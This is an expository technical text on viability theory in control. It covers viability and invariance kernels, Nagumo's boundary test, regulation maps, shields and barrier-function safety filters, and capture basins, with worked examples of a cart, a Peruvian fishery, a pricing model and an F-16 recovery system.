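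Finally, a system may be able to stay within each of its limits separately but not all of them at once. Suppose it has two needs, each of which rises by 1 unit an hour and must stay below 10. The system can attend to only one need at a time, and doing so relieves that need by 1.5 units an hour, so its level falls by 0.5 an hour overall. The system could manage either need alone, but together they rise by 2 units an hour and it can relieve at most 1.5, so their total grows by at least 0.5 an hour. Even if both needs start at zero, the total reaches 20 within 40 hours, and by then at least one need has reached 10.

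A short test can miss this failure. A system that divides its time evenly has both needs at about 6 after 24 hours, with no limit broken. Testing each need separately would miss it too. Loosening the limits to 20 would only delay the failure, to 80 hours at most. The system doesn't have enough time, because each need requires attention for 1/1.5, or two thirds, of every hour, and the two together require four thirds.

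Suppose the designer raises the rate of relief to 2.2 units an hour. The two needs now take up 2/2.2 of the time, or about 91%. The remaining 9% may not be enough if the system loses time whenever it switches between them, as an animal does when it walks from food to water. If each switch takes half an hour, an 11-hour cycle works, with 5 hours for each need and an hour lost to switching. Each need rises by 6 units while it waits, which is well within the limit. If each switch takes an hour, the cycle has to last at least 22 hours, with 10 hours for each need and 2 hours lost to switching. Each need then rises by at least 12 units while it waits, which exceeds the limit even though there is enough time on average. The viability kernel is therefore empty, meaning that the system can't stay within its limits from any starting state.

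## Finding the states from which the limits can be kept

The system with two needs and slow switching has an empty viability kernel. At the other extreme, the kernel is the whole of K, and a controller that starts anywhere within the limits can stay within them. In most problems, only part of K is viable. The rest consists of states from which no controller can stay within the limits, such as when the lorry is speeding towards a wall one metre away.

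If F(x) is the set of velocities available in state x, the *viability kernel* of K is

Viab(K) = {x₀ ∈ K : some trajectory with x(0) = x₀ and x′ ∈ F(x) stays in K for all t ≥ 0}.

*Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders* (De Lara, Gajardo and Vicencio, 2020) extends the definition to limits on actions as well as states. This suits fishing, where a minimum catch is a limit on the fleet's actions and a minimum fish stock is a limit on states.

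A system that leaves the kernel can't return to it without first breaking a limit. If it could, it would have a trajectory that stays in K until it reaches the kernel and then stays in K forever, so its state outside the kernel would already be in the kernel. To keep the limits, a controller therefore has to keep the system inside the kernel, which the system may leave long before it reaches the edge of K.

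### The cart's kernel

Suppose the cart between the walls at −1 and 1 is at position p and moving right at speed v. Under full braking, u = −1, it loses one unit of speed per unit of time, so it stops after v units of time. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels a distance of v²/2. If p + v²/2 is at most 1, the cart stops before the wall or just as it touches it, and can then stay there with u = 0. If p + v²/2 is more than 1, it hits the wall whatever the controller does, because no other choice of actions keeps the speed lower at any moment. The condition for a cart moving left is the mirror image. The kernel is therefore the set of states with

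−1 ≤ p ≤ 1 − v²/2 when v ≥ 0, and −1 + v²/2 ≤ p ≤ 1 when v ≤ 0.

A cart at the midpoint with speed 1.2 needs a distance of 0.72 to stop, so its state is in the kernel. At speed 1.5 it needs 1.125, but the wall is only 1 away. The cart hasn't broken any limit yet, but even under full braking it will hit the wall one unit of time later at speed 0.5. The constraint set K allows any speed, but the highest speed in the kernel is 2, which is possible only when the cart is at one wall and heading for the other.

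Engineers call this system the double integrator and often test new methods on it. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) used a version with accelerations of up to 0.5 and limits of 5 on both position and speed, because a standard numerical program could compute the correct kernel for comparison. The set the learning method found matched it closely. In this version the stopping distance is v², so the kernel covers about 42% of K, and no control can keep the system within the limits from the rest.

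A formula is harder to find when the controller has more ways to escape. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) studies a vehicle that must avoid a circular obstacle. The vehicle can swerve as well as brake, and its state has four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The paper computes the kernel numerically.

### A test at the boundary

One can work out every trajectory for the cart, but not for most systems. In 1942 the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a theorem that makes it possible to check velocities instead. A trajectory can leave a closed set only through its boundary, so one checks the directions in which the system can move there.

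The check needs a notion of "not pointing out of K" that also works at corners and other awkward places. Georges Bouligand and Francesco Severi had independently supplied one in the early 1930s. The *contingent cone* to K at x, written T_K(x), is the set of directions w for which

lim inf d(x + hw, K)/h = 0 as h shrinks to zero through positive values,

where d is the distance to K. In other words, one can find steps as short as one likes in the direction w that miss K by an amount that is tiny compared with the length of the step. At a point in the interior of K, every direction qualifies. On a smooth stretch of boundary, the cone contains the directions that point inwards or run along the edge. At the corner of a square it contains only the quarter of the directions that lie between the two sides.

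Directions along the edge of K have to count as allowed, even when a straight step in such a direction leaves K. If K is a disc of radius 1, a state that circles forever on the rim never leaves K, although it moves in a tangent direction at every moment. A short straight step of length h along the tangent ends about h²/2 outside the disc. This distance divided by h is about h/2, which goes to zero as h shrinks.

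Nagumo's theorem applies to a system with one velocity f(x) in each state, where f is continuous and K is closed. From every state in K, at least one trajectory stays in K for some time if and only if f(x) belongs to T_K(x) for every x in K. The condition always holds in the interior of K, so one only has to check the boundary, and this can be done without solving the equation, as Raynaud, Maghenem and Hably (2025) emphasise. According to Aubin, mathematicians apparently forgot the theorem and rediscovered it many times over the next twenty years.

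Aubin's proof builds the trajectory from short steps. Each step starts at a state x in K, moves for a time h at velocity f(x), and then jumps to the nearest point of K. Because f(x) is in the contingent cone, the jump is at most εh, where ε is small. Over a period T, the jumps add up to at most εT, and ε tends to zero as the steps get shorter. The broken lines then converge to an actual trajectory of the system that lies in K.

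The theorem guarantees only that at least one such trajectory exists. Let K be the numbers x ≤ 0, and let x′ = 2√|x|. At 0 the velocity is 0, which passes the test, and one trajectory stays at 0 forever. But x = t² also starts at 0 and satisfies the equation, and it leaves K immediately.

When the system has a choice of velocities, the *viability theorem* states that K is viable if and only if, at every x in K, at least one velocity in F(x) belongs to T_K(x). The cart's constraint set fails this test. At the right-hand wall, the cone contains only directions in which p does not increase, but if the cart is moving right, p increases whatever the acceleration. The kernel passes the test. On its curved edge, where p + v²/2 = 1 and v is positive, p + v²/2 changes at the rate v + vu = v(1 + u). This rate is zero under full braking (u = −1) and positive for every other action, so only full braking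 keeps the cart in the kernel.

### What the theorem's conditions rule out

Aubin and Frankowska (1989) state the theorem in *Dynamic Regulation of Controlled Systems, Inertia Principle and Heavy Viable Solutions*. They assume that K is closed and that the velocity sets are non-empty, bounded, closed and convex, vary upper semicontinuously with the state, and grow at most linearly. Maderner gives an equivalent list for systems written with explicit actions. The cart satisfies all these conditions. Without them, a system can pass the test and still fail to stay in K.

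Suppose K contains the temperatures strictly between 18 and 22 °C, and a room warms steadily by one degree an hour. K is an open set, so every state in it is an interior point, where every direction of change passes the test. The test therefore holds throughout K, yet the room leaves K within four hours. If K is required to be closed, it also includes the end points, and the test fails at 22 °C because the room is still warming.

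Linear growth means the speed of change is at most c(‖x‖ + 1) for some constant c, where ‖x‖ is the size of the state. Without it, a trajectory can grow to infinity in a finite time. For example, if x′ = x² and x starts at 1, then x = 1/(1 − t). This trajectory never leaves the set of numbers x ≥ 1, but it exists only until t = 1. If K is bounded, a trajectory that stays in K can't grow to infinity.

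The other two conditions deal with sudden switches. Suppose a thermostat cools a room by one degree an hour at 20 °C and above, and warms it by one degree an hour below 20 °C. If K is the range from 18 to 22 °C, end points included, it passes the test, because the room warms at 18 °C and cools at 22 °C. But no trajectory can start at 20 °C. The room can't get warmer, because it cools above 20 °C, or cooler, because it warms below 20 °C. It also can't stay at 20 °C, because zero is not one of its velocities there.

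*Upper semicontinuity* requires, roughly, that velocities available at states ever closer to x are also available at x. Here it makes both warming and cooling available at 20 °C, but the room still can't stay at that temperature. *Convexity* requires each velocity set to contain every average of its members. This adds a velocity of zero, so the room can stay at 20 °C. Aubin and Cellina propose the same repair for differential equations with jumps in general, replacing the equation with the smallest inclusion that is upper semicontinuous and has convex velocity sets.

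The added velocity represents ever faster switching between heating and cooling. No real heater can do this, although a fast one can hold the room in a very narrow band. A convex model therefore slightly overstates what the equipment can do when the constraint set is extremely thin, and a designer who relies on it should check how fast the equipment can switch.

### The largest set that passes

A set that passes the test at each of its states is a *viability domain*. Aubin and Frankowska define the viability kernel as the largest closed viability domain inside K, and prove that it is the same set as the one defined by trajectories. Every viability domain inside K lies in the kernel, because a system that starts in such a domain can stay there, and therefore in K. The kernel is itself viable, because every state on a trajectory that stays in K forever is also the start of such a trajectory,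 and so belongs to the kernel.

A designer can use this to prove that some states are safe without finding the whole kernel. For the cart, one such set of states is the disc p² + v² ≤ 1, with the acceleration set to u = −p, as if a spring pulled the cart towards the midpoint. Then p² + v² changes at the rate 2pv + 2vu = 0, so the cart never leaves the disc. The disc covers about 59% of the kernel. A state outside a known viability domain can still be safe. For example, the cart at the midpoint with speed 1.2 is outside the disc but can still stop in time.

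If no non-empty subset of K passes, the kernel is empty and every trajectory leaves K in finite time. Aubin calls such a set a *repeller*. An empty kernel shows that the limits and the available velocities are incompatible, but not which to change. For the system with two needs that loses an hour at every switch, raising both limits from 10 to 13 would be enough, because each need then rises by 12 units while it waits. Faster switching would also work. Aubin and colleagues treat both remedies, changing the constraints and changing the dynamics, under the heading of restoring viability.

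### When every trajectory has to stay inside

If nobody controls the velocities, or if the controller might choose badly, one needs the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which every trajectory stays in K forever. Maggiore, Rawn and Lehn (2012) define it as the largest invariant subset of K in *Invariance Kernels of Single-Input Planar Nonlinear Systems*. They note that control theorists associate it with robustness, and that it has been used to define a stability margin for wind turbines.

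For the original cart, the viability kernel has an area of 16/3, but the invariance kernel is empty because holding u at 1 eventually drives the cart into the right-hand wall from any state. A cart without an engine can have a nonempty invariance kernel. Suppose friction alone slows it by 0.25 units of speed per unit of time, the brakes can raise this to as much as 1, and a stopped cart stays stopped. With full braking, it stops within a distance of v²/2, so its viability kernel is the same as the original cart's. With no braking, it needs a distance of 2v² to stop, so a cart moving right is in the invariance kernel only if p + 2v² ≤ 1.

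| Speed at the midpoint | What happens |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.71 | The cart stops in time whatever the brakes do |
| From about 0.71 to 1.41 | It stops in time only with enough braking |
| Above about 1.41 | It hits the wall even with full braking |

The invariance kernel has half the area of the viability kernel. Its curved edge is the path of a cart that coasts to a stop exactly at the wall. Maggiore and colleagues prove a general version of this for systems with two state variables and one input. Under mild conditions, any part of the invariance kernel's boundary that isn't also on the boundary of K consists of pieces of trajectories along which the input takes one of its extreme values.

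The boundary test for invariance is stricter because every available velocity must lie in the contingent cone. The velocities must also vary smoothly enough with the state to exclude escapes like x = t² in the example above. When a controller and a disturbance both influence the velocity, neither kernel quite fits, because the controller can act to keep the state within the limits but the disturbance may still push it out.

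### Anchovy and hake off Peru

In *Ecosystem Viable Yields*, De Lara, Ocaña and colleagues (2018) calculated a viability kernel for two fish off Peru, anchovy and the hake that eat them. They wanted to improve on *maximum sustainable yield*, the largest constant catch that a stock can support indefinitely. At a 2002 summit in Johannesburg, governments committed to restoring fish stocks to levels that could produce this yield. Fishery scientists usually calculate it for one species at a time and assume that the stock is in equilibrium. De Lara and colleagues instead looked for minimum catches of both species that a manager could guarantee every year while adjusting the actual catches as the stocks changed.

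The state is the pair (y, z), the stocks of anchovy and hake in millions of tonnes. The model moves forward one year at a time:

next year's y = y(2.25 − 0.0335y − 1.22z) − anchovy catch

next year's z = z(0.945 + 0.04845y) − hake catch

Anchovy multiply quickly, but crowding and hake slow their population growth. Hake numbers decline slowly without anchovy and increase when anchovy are plentiful. The limits are minimum stocks of 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 200,000 tonnes of hake, and a minimum annual catch of each species.

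The boundary test doesn't work in a model with yearly steps, because a stock can jump past its limit without being at it. The kernel still has a simple formula. If stocks at their minimum levels can replace themselves after the minimum catches, a state is viable exactly when both stocks are above their minimums now and would still be above them next year after the minimum catches. Looking one year ahead is enough because the manager can then fish both stocks down to their minimum levels, where the minimum catches can continue forever. This policy is drastic, but a state belongs to the kernel as long as at least one policy keeps the limits.

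In the study's model, the minimum anchovy stock of 7 million tonnes grows to about 12.4 million, which leaves 5,399,000 tonnes a year to catch. The same calculation for hake gives 56,800 tonnes a year. A manager in the model could have guaranteed both catches from 1971 onwards. The actual fleet caught far more anchovy in 1971, and stocks stayed well below the minimum levels for fourteen years.

A larger stock of predators can make the limits harder to keep. Suppose there are 7 million tonnes of anchovy and 300,000 tonnes of hake. Both stocks meet their limits, and there are more hake than required. The extra hake eat so many anchovy that, after a catch of 5,399,000 tonnes, only about 6.1 million tonnes of anchovy remain the next year. The state is in K but outside the kernel. From there, the manager could guarantee an anchovy catch of only about 4.5 million tonnes a year. A quota calculated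 for anchovy alone would not account for the anchovy eaten by the extra hake.

Several limitations of the model make the yields uncertain. De Lara and colleagues fitted five parameters to eleven years of data, from 1971 to 1981, a period they chose partly because it had no strong El Niño in the middle. El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, has a large effect on anchovy, but the model includes no such shocks. It also leaves out the ages of the fish, other predators such as mackerel and seabirds, and the other prey that hake eat. The formula assumes that the manager can control the catch of each species separately, which is false if the same nets catch both.

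De Lara and colleagues point out that Peru's quotas for 2006 and 2007 were fairly close to the yields in their study. The anchovy quotas were 4.25 and 5 million tonnes, and the hake quotas were 55,000 and 35,000 tonnes. This is weak support, because officials can allow a catch that the stocks can't sustain. They also don't recommend their figures for current management, because the data were about thirty years old and the stocks had since become depleted.

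They describe the yields as "crisis limits" rather than targets, because a manager who guarantees the maximum leaves the system close to the edge of the kernel. With both stocks at their minimum levels, there is no margin. If anchovy produced 5% less than the model predicts, taking the guaranteed catch would leave about 6.4 million tonnes the following year, below the limit of 7 million.

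## Working out which actions are allowed

A controller that starts in the viability kernel still has to choose an action at every moment, and some of the available actions would take it out. The *regulation map*, R, gives the set of actions that do not. If f(x, u) is the velocity that action u produces in state x, U(x) is the set of actions available there, and T_K(x) is the contingent cone to K, then

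R(x) = {u ∈ U(x) : f(x, u) ∈ T_K(x)}.

R(x) therefore contains the actions whose velocity does not point out of K. Under the conditions of the viability theorem, K is viable exactly when R(x) is never empty. Aubin and Frankowska add that a trajectory that stays in K uses an action from R(x) at almost every instant.

If K is not viable, the map has to use the kernel instead. A map for K would allow the cart any acceleration between the walls, even when it can no longer stop in time. A map for the kernel leaves those states out. It allows any acceleration from −1 to 1 in the interior of the kernel and only full braking on the curved edge.

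Optimal control usually produces a single action for each state, whereas a regulation map produces a set. Aubin and Frankowska (1984), in *Heavy Viable Trajectories of Controlled Systems*, argued that larger sets make regulation more flexible and therefore more robust. If one action becomes unavailable, the controller can take another from the same set. *Viable Control of an Epidemiological Model* (2015) considers a city that fumigates mosquitoes to keep the share of infected people below a limit. When the limit is moderately strict, fumigating at full strength all the time works, but so does any policy that turns the epidemic back whenever it reaches the edge of the kernel, so the city can fumigate less at other times.

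### A price that limits consumption

Aubin and Frankowska worked out the map for a market with one consumer and one scarce good. Consumption x would grow exponentially if the good were free, and a price u slows it down:

x′ = ax − u, with u ≥ 0 and 0 ≤ x ≤ b.

| Consumption | Allowed prices | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | Only 0 | A positive price would push consumption below zero |
| Between 0 and b | Any price from 0 upwards | Consumption is not at a limit |
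| x = b | ab or more | A lower price would let consumption rise past b |

Once consumption reaches zero, it stays there, because the price cannot go negative to restart it. The limits allow zero consumption, so a designer who wants the consumer to have some of the good must set the lower limit above zero.

Suppose a and b are both 1, consumption is 0.6 and the price is 0.5. Consumption rises to its limit in about 1.6 units of time. The map allows a price of 0.5 until that moment and then requires at least 1, so the price has to jump.

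Real prices take time to change, so Aubin and Frankowska limited the speed of price changes to c. The price then becomes part of the state, and the controller chooses how fast it rises or falls. The kernel becomes a set of pairs of consumption and price. If the price is u and below ab, it has to start rising by the time consumption reaches

u/a + c/a² − (c/a²)e^(a(u − ab)/c),

a threshold that they call a "last warning". With a = b = c = 1 and a price of 0.5, the threshold is about 0.893. If the price starts rising at full speed there, it reaches 1 half a unit of time later, just as consumption does, and both can then stay at 1. If it starts rising only when consumption is 0.9, consumption overshoots the limit. If prices could change only half as fast, the threshold would be about 0.816.

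Consumption also has a lower threshold. At a price of 0.5, consumption falls if it starts below 0.5, and the price must start falling before consumption drops below about 0.107. Otherwise consumption reaches zero while the price is still positive. The map previously allowed every price when consumption was between its limits, but it now rules out many prices well before consumption reaches either limit.

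### Picking one of the allowed actions

One rule for picking an action is to use the smallest allowed one at each moment, which gives a *slow* solution. If the price can jump, this means charging nothing until consumption reaches 1 and then charging 1 forever. Choosing the smallest action at each moment does not always give the smallest total over time. Starting from a consumption of 0.2, the slow rule's prices add up to about 8.4 over ten units of time, while a constant price of 0.2 would hold consumption at 0.2 and add up to 2.

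A *heavy* solution follows Aubin's inertia principle by keeping the current action until it stops working, then changing it as slowly as the limits allow. With a consumption of 0.6, a price of 0.5 and a speed limit of 1, the price stays the same for about 1.4 units of time, until consumption reaches the threshold of 0.893. The price then has to rise at full speed, because there is no time left for a gentler change. Aubin and Frankowska divide the viable states into *viability cells*, each containing the states that a single unchanging action can regulate. A heavy solution changes its action only when it leaves a cell.

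A controller can also choose at random from R(x) or use a second objective to rank the actions. Ghanbarpour, Isaly and colleagues (2022) took the second approach in *Optimal Safety for Constrained Differential Inclusions using Nonsmooth Control Barrier Functions*, choosing the action that minimizes an objective function from a set of safe actions. They gave conditions under which the chosen action varies continuously with the state, so that a small change in the state does not make the controller jump between actions.

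Random choice is satisficing because it accepts any action that is good enough. The heavy rule is close to Simon's account of people who stay with an option until it no longer meets their threshold. Slow solutions minimise the size of the action, and heavy solutions minimise the speed at which it changes, but both do so only for the present moment and only among actions that already keep the limits. The problem becomes one of full optimisation when the second objective covers the whole future, such as total profit or distance travelled. A maximiser restricted by the limits will then often run the system right up to them if doing so increases profit or distance.

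### Permissive strategies and shields

Engineers and computer scientists have used other methods to find similar sets of allowed actions. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control* for systems that move between separate states when events occur, such as a machine starting or a part arriving. A supervisor watches the system and disables some of the events. *Maximally Permissive Controlled System Synthesis for Modal Logic* (2014) builds on their framework with the aim of finding a *maximally permissive* supervisor, which disables only what it must to meet the requirements.

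The same idea appears in *safety games*, in which a controller plays against its environment and wins if the system stays in a set of safe states forever. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) defines a maximally permissive strategy as one that includes every winning strategy. According to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a safety game has at most one such strategy, and it depends only on the current state. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

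Goals of reaching something generally have no such strategy. A robot that must eventually get to a charger can wait one step or a hundred and still succeed. A strategy that included all these possibilities would have to allow waiting at every step, so a robot that followed it could wait forever. With limits, by contrast, the acceptable actions in each state form a single set, and any choice from those sets keeps the system within the limits.

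A reinforcement learner has to try out actions, some of which may be dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed a *shield* that prevents the unsafe ones. One kind of shield gives the learner a list of safe actions before it chooses. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) computes this list from a safety game, so that the system can stay safe whatever the environment does. A shield needs no information about the learner's inner workings. In the 2017 experiments, shielded agents did at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. The main drawback is that someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

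In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021), Massiani, Heim and Trimpe tried to learn the allowed actions from experience instead. They considered a device that replaces an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. The device must correctly classify that action and any unsafe action at least as close to the proposal, but it does not need the whole set of safe actions. They tested this on a simulated hovering craft with one state variable and one action. After 20 trials, the learned set of allowed state–action pairs was 43% too small, but the actions taken differed from the best safe ones by only 2% of the action range on average.

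The craft failed four times while learning, so the method suits simulations and systems where failure is acceptable. The learned set may also be wrong for a different controller. When a random controller proposed the actions instead, the method had to learn almost the whole set, because the controller might propose any unsafe action.

### Safety filters and barrier functions

In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to introduce *safety filters*, which pass a proposed action if it is in the allowed set and replace it otherwise. The proposals may come from a pilot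 or from a neural network that nobody has been able to verify. If the filter is correct and its model of the system is accurate, the system stays safe whatever the proposals are.

The filter on the F-16 switches to a fixed recovery manoeuvre. Other filters make the smallest change that is enough, by choosing the allowed action u that minimises ‖u − u_proposed‖². To describe the allowed set, engineers often use a function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The boundary test then requires h′ ≥ 0 wherever h = 0. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this is impractical in a filter, because it applies only exactly on the edge, which has no volume. They use the *barrier inequality* instead, as does *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026):

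h′ ≥ −α(h) everywhere in the safe set,

where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. If some available action satisfies the inequality in every state, h is a *control barrier function*. On the edge, where h is zero, the inequality is the same as the boundary test. It is more cautious in the interior, where the boundary test allows everything, because it limits how fast h can fall. With α(h) = kh, for example, h can fall no faster than exponential decay at rate k.

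When the cart is moving right, h can be 1 − p − v²/2, the distance that would remain between the cart and the wall if it braked fully from now on. Then h′ = −v(1 + u), so the barrier inequality becomes u ≤ kh/v − 1. When the cart is at the midpoint with speed 1, h is 0.5.

| Condition | Allowed accelerations |
|---|---|
| Boundary test | −1 to 1 |
| Barrier inequality, k = 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Barrier inequality, k = 2 | −1 to 0 |
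| Barrier inequality, k = 1 | −1 to −0.5 |

The inequality still allows a set of actions in each state. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) notes that any controller that chooses from these sets keeps the system safe, as long as its action varies smoothly enough with the state. The barrier inequality therefore defines a smaller version of the regulation map, with fewer actions near the edge.

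### The edge of danger

A filter that acts only at the boundary lets the system come as close to danger as the limits permit. Suppose the cart is at rest at the midpoint and its controller keeps commanding full acceleration. A filter based on the regulation map does nothing until the cart reaches 0.5 at speed 1, then brakes fully, and the cart stops just as it touches the wall. If braking starts 0.1 time units late, the cart hits the wall at a speed of about 0.65. The heavy solution in the price example also ends up on the boundary, with consumption permanently at its limit. In both cases, the limits hold only if the model, the measurements and the timing are right.

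The F-16 system's designers chose to have it intervene late. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot thought that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off.

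Late intervention makes sense for pilots, who normally stay away from the ground. It is much riskier with a controller that performs better at the limit, because the system then spends much of its time there. The designer can add a safety margin by shrinking the safe set. The system may still stay at the edge of the smaller set, but that edge is further from danger.

The barrier inequality makes the filter act earlier. With k = 1, it starts holding the accelerating cart back at about 0.09 instead of 0.5. If the controller keeps pushing, the cart still creeps towards the wall, because the inequality limits how fast h falls, not how low it gets. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version for systems that move in steps, where a parameter s sets the largest share of the current safety margin that can be lost in one step. With s = 1, the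 filter only forbids leaving the set. With s = 0.1, at least about 35% of the margin remains after ten steps.

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) studies *entropy regularisation*, which, unlike the methods above, gives the controller a reason to prefer the middle of the safe set. A learning agent receives a bonus for spreading its choices across many actions, equal to the entropy of its choices multiplied by a number called the temperature. An agent restricted to a state's n safe actions can have an entropy of at most ln n. In one experiment, an agent had to walk past a fenced-off cliff. It had four possible moves in most squares but only three next to the cliff, so its maximum entropy fell from about 1.39 to 1.10 there. At higher temperatures, it kept further away from the cliff and took longer to reach its target.

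Entropy measures how varied the agent's actual choices are, so the agent earns the bonus for having many actions only by using them and ending up in the states they lead to. Counting the safe actions in each state instead would reward the agent for being in a state with many, even if most of them led to states with very few.

Massiani and colleagues also trained a simulated pendulum to lean towards an angle of 40°, which its motor was too weak to hold. It failed if it tipped beyond 90°. They trained it without disturbances and then added random ones of up to half the motor's maximum strength. Pendulums trained at a temperature of 0.1 avoided failure in 16% of trials on average, while those trained at 0.5 avoided it in practically all trials but leaned less far towards the target. A one-legged hopping robot also tended to become more robust at higher temperatures, but the results varied widely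 between training runs, and in some the robot learned to stand still.

These experiments support Aubin and Frankowska's claim that larger sets of actions make regulation more robust, at least against disturbances to the actions themselves. Massiani and colleagues have not proved that the effect holds in general, but they did prove that penalties for failure can approximate hard limits as closely as one likes. An agent that chooses at random always has some chance of taking a fatal action, so they tested the version that takes its most probable action. This version is safe if the penalty is large enough. In their cliff experiments, any fixed penalty eventually became too small as the temperature rose.

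Entropy is also a crude measure of how much freedom the agent has. Adding a second action with the same effect as an existing one would raise the agent's maximum entropy without letting it reach any new states. And the method maximises the number of open options, which is no longer satisficing and may reward a kind of power.

A filter can also hold a system at the edge when the system's target is elsewhere. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies controllers that would reach their target from any starting state if nothing interfered. With a filter added, the system can come to rest somewhere else, go round in a loop or drift away without end. Suppose a robot that can move in any direction heads straight for a door with a round pillar in the way. When it reaches the pillar, the allowed movement closest to "straight ahead" is no movement, so the robot stays within every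 limit but never reaches the door.

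## Adding a target to reach

A robot that stops at a pillar and never reaches its door has kept every limit but failed at its job. Many tasks require reaching a target as well as staying within limits. An aircraft has to stay within safe speeds and also land. To state such a goal, a designer specifies both a constraint set K and a *target* C inside it.

The *capture basin* of C in K is the set of states from which at least one trajectory reaches C in finite time without leaving K on the way:

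Capt(K, C) = {x₀ ∈ K : some trajectory with x(0) = x₀ has x(T) ∈ C for some T ≥ 0, and x(t) ∈ K for all t from 0 to T}.

If nobody controls the system, the designer needs the *absorption basin*, the set of states from which every trajectory reaches the target while staying within the limits. *Constructing and exploring wells of energy landscapes* defines both this set and the *capture basin*, the set of states from which at least one trajectory does so.

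A system in the capture basin may have to start by moving away from its target. *Capture Basin Approximation using Interval Analysis* (Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin, 2011) describes a standard test problem in which a car's engine is too weak to climb a hill from a standing start. The car has to back up the opposite slope first and use the run down to gain speed, so a controller that always heads straight for the target would never reach it.

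A looser goal requires only that the system stay in K until it reaches C, or forever if it never does. Aubin and colleagues (2011) include trajectories that meet this goal in their theory in *Viability and Capturability*. The states from which such a trajectory is possible form the *viability kernel with a target*, which is the union of the viability kernel and the capture basin. *Dynamic Decision Modeling for Viable Short and Long Term Production Policies* instead uses the name for a capture basin with a fixed arrival time.

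If the cart without an engine stands still at the midpoint and the target is further to the right, it can stay off the walls forever but can't reach the target, so its state belongs to the viability kernel with a target but not to the capture basin. The two sets coincide if every trajectory that starts in K outside C eventually leaves that region. If, in addition, K and C are closed and the velocities meet the viability theorem's conditions, the boundary test also works for the capture basin. The basin is then the largest closed set that contains C and lies within K, and in which every state outside C has at least one velocity that doesn't point out of the set.

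### What happens after arrival

The definition of the capture basin places no condition on what happens after the state reaches the target. Suppose the target for the original cart, which has an engine, is any position between 0.5 and 0.7, at any speed. A cart that leaves the midpoint at speed 1.5 reaches 0.5 while still inside K, so its starting state is in the capture basin. The same is true of a cart that leaves the midpoint at speed 100. But even under full braking, the slower cart passes 0.5 at a speed of about 1.12, which is too fast to stop before the wall.

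This doesn't matter if the task ends on arrival. Chapel and Deffuant (2011), in *Inner and Outer Capture Basin Approximation with Support Vector Machines*, study a boat with a top speed of 0.44 in a river flowing at 0.6 to 1. The boat always drifts downstream, so without somewhere to stop it must eventually leave the permitted stretch, and the viability kernel is empty. From some places upstream the boat can reach an island, where it can stop for good in their model, so the capture basin is the right set to compute.

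If the system keeps running after arrival, the designer can aim only at the part of the target in the viability kernel of K. The cart must then be going no faster than 1 if it arrives at 0.5, and no faster than about 0.77 if it arrives at 0.7. A stricter goal is to reach the target and remain there. The cart without an engine shows how these goals differ, since it can't come back after overshooting.

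| Speed at the midpoint, moving right | What the cart can do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | It stops short of the target |
| From 0.5 to about 1.18 | It can stop inside the target |
| From about 1.18 to 1.41 | It overshoots the target but can stop before the wall |
| Above about 1.41 | It passes through the target and hits the wall |

The cart can start at speeds from 0.5 to 1.41 if it only has to reach the part of the target inside the kernel, but only at speeds up to 1.18 if it has to stay in the target. A cart with an engine can overshoot, stop and reverse, so the same starting states work for both goals.

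Whenever the target is viable, its capture basin lies inside the viability kernel of K, because the system can travel to the target and then stay there (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017, *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*). Aubin (1987) showed in *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem* that the target must be viable if the system is allowed infinitely long to reach it.

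The rule also gives a way to find a kernel. Turriff and Broucke (2009), in *A Method to Construct Viability Kernels for Nonlinear Control Systems*, consider only the states in which a system is safe but heading towards danger. Their target is the set of states in which the system has stopped getting closer to danger. They point out that this makes sense only if the system can stay safe after reaching the target. For a cart moving right, the target is to be at rest, and the capture basin is the right-moving half of the cart's kernel.

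### Scoring a trajectory by its worst moment

Control engineers call the capture basin a *reach-avoid set* and usually describe it with a value function. In 2011, Kostas Margellos and John Lygeros published a continuous-time version that also allows for an opponent. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) uses a value function for systems that move in steps.

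Let l(x) be positive in safe states and zero or negative in forbidden ones, and let r(x) be positive only in the target. If a trajectory arrives at time t, its score is either r at that moment or the lowest value of l up to then, whichever is smaller. The value V(x) is the best score that any policy and any arrival time can achieve from x. It is positive exactly when the system can reach the target safely. If f(x, u) is the next state, V satisfies

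V(x) = max over u of min{ l(x), max{ r(x), V(f(x, u)) } }.

In words, the system must be safe now, and it must either be in the target already or be able to move to a state from which it can reach the target safely.

For the cart, one could take l = 1 − |p| and r = 0.1 − |p − 0.6|. Starting from the midpoint at speed 1.5, the value is 0.1, because the cart passes through the middle of the target before it hits the wall. Like the capture basin, the value function does not account for what happens after the cart reaches the target. To correct this, one can replace r with the smaller of r and the cart's stopping margin, which is 1 − p − v²/2 when it is moving right. The value then drops to −0.125, because the cart would need 0.125 more distance to stop before the wall.

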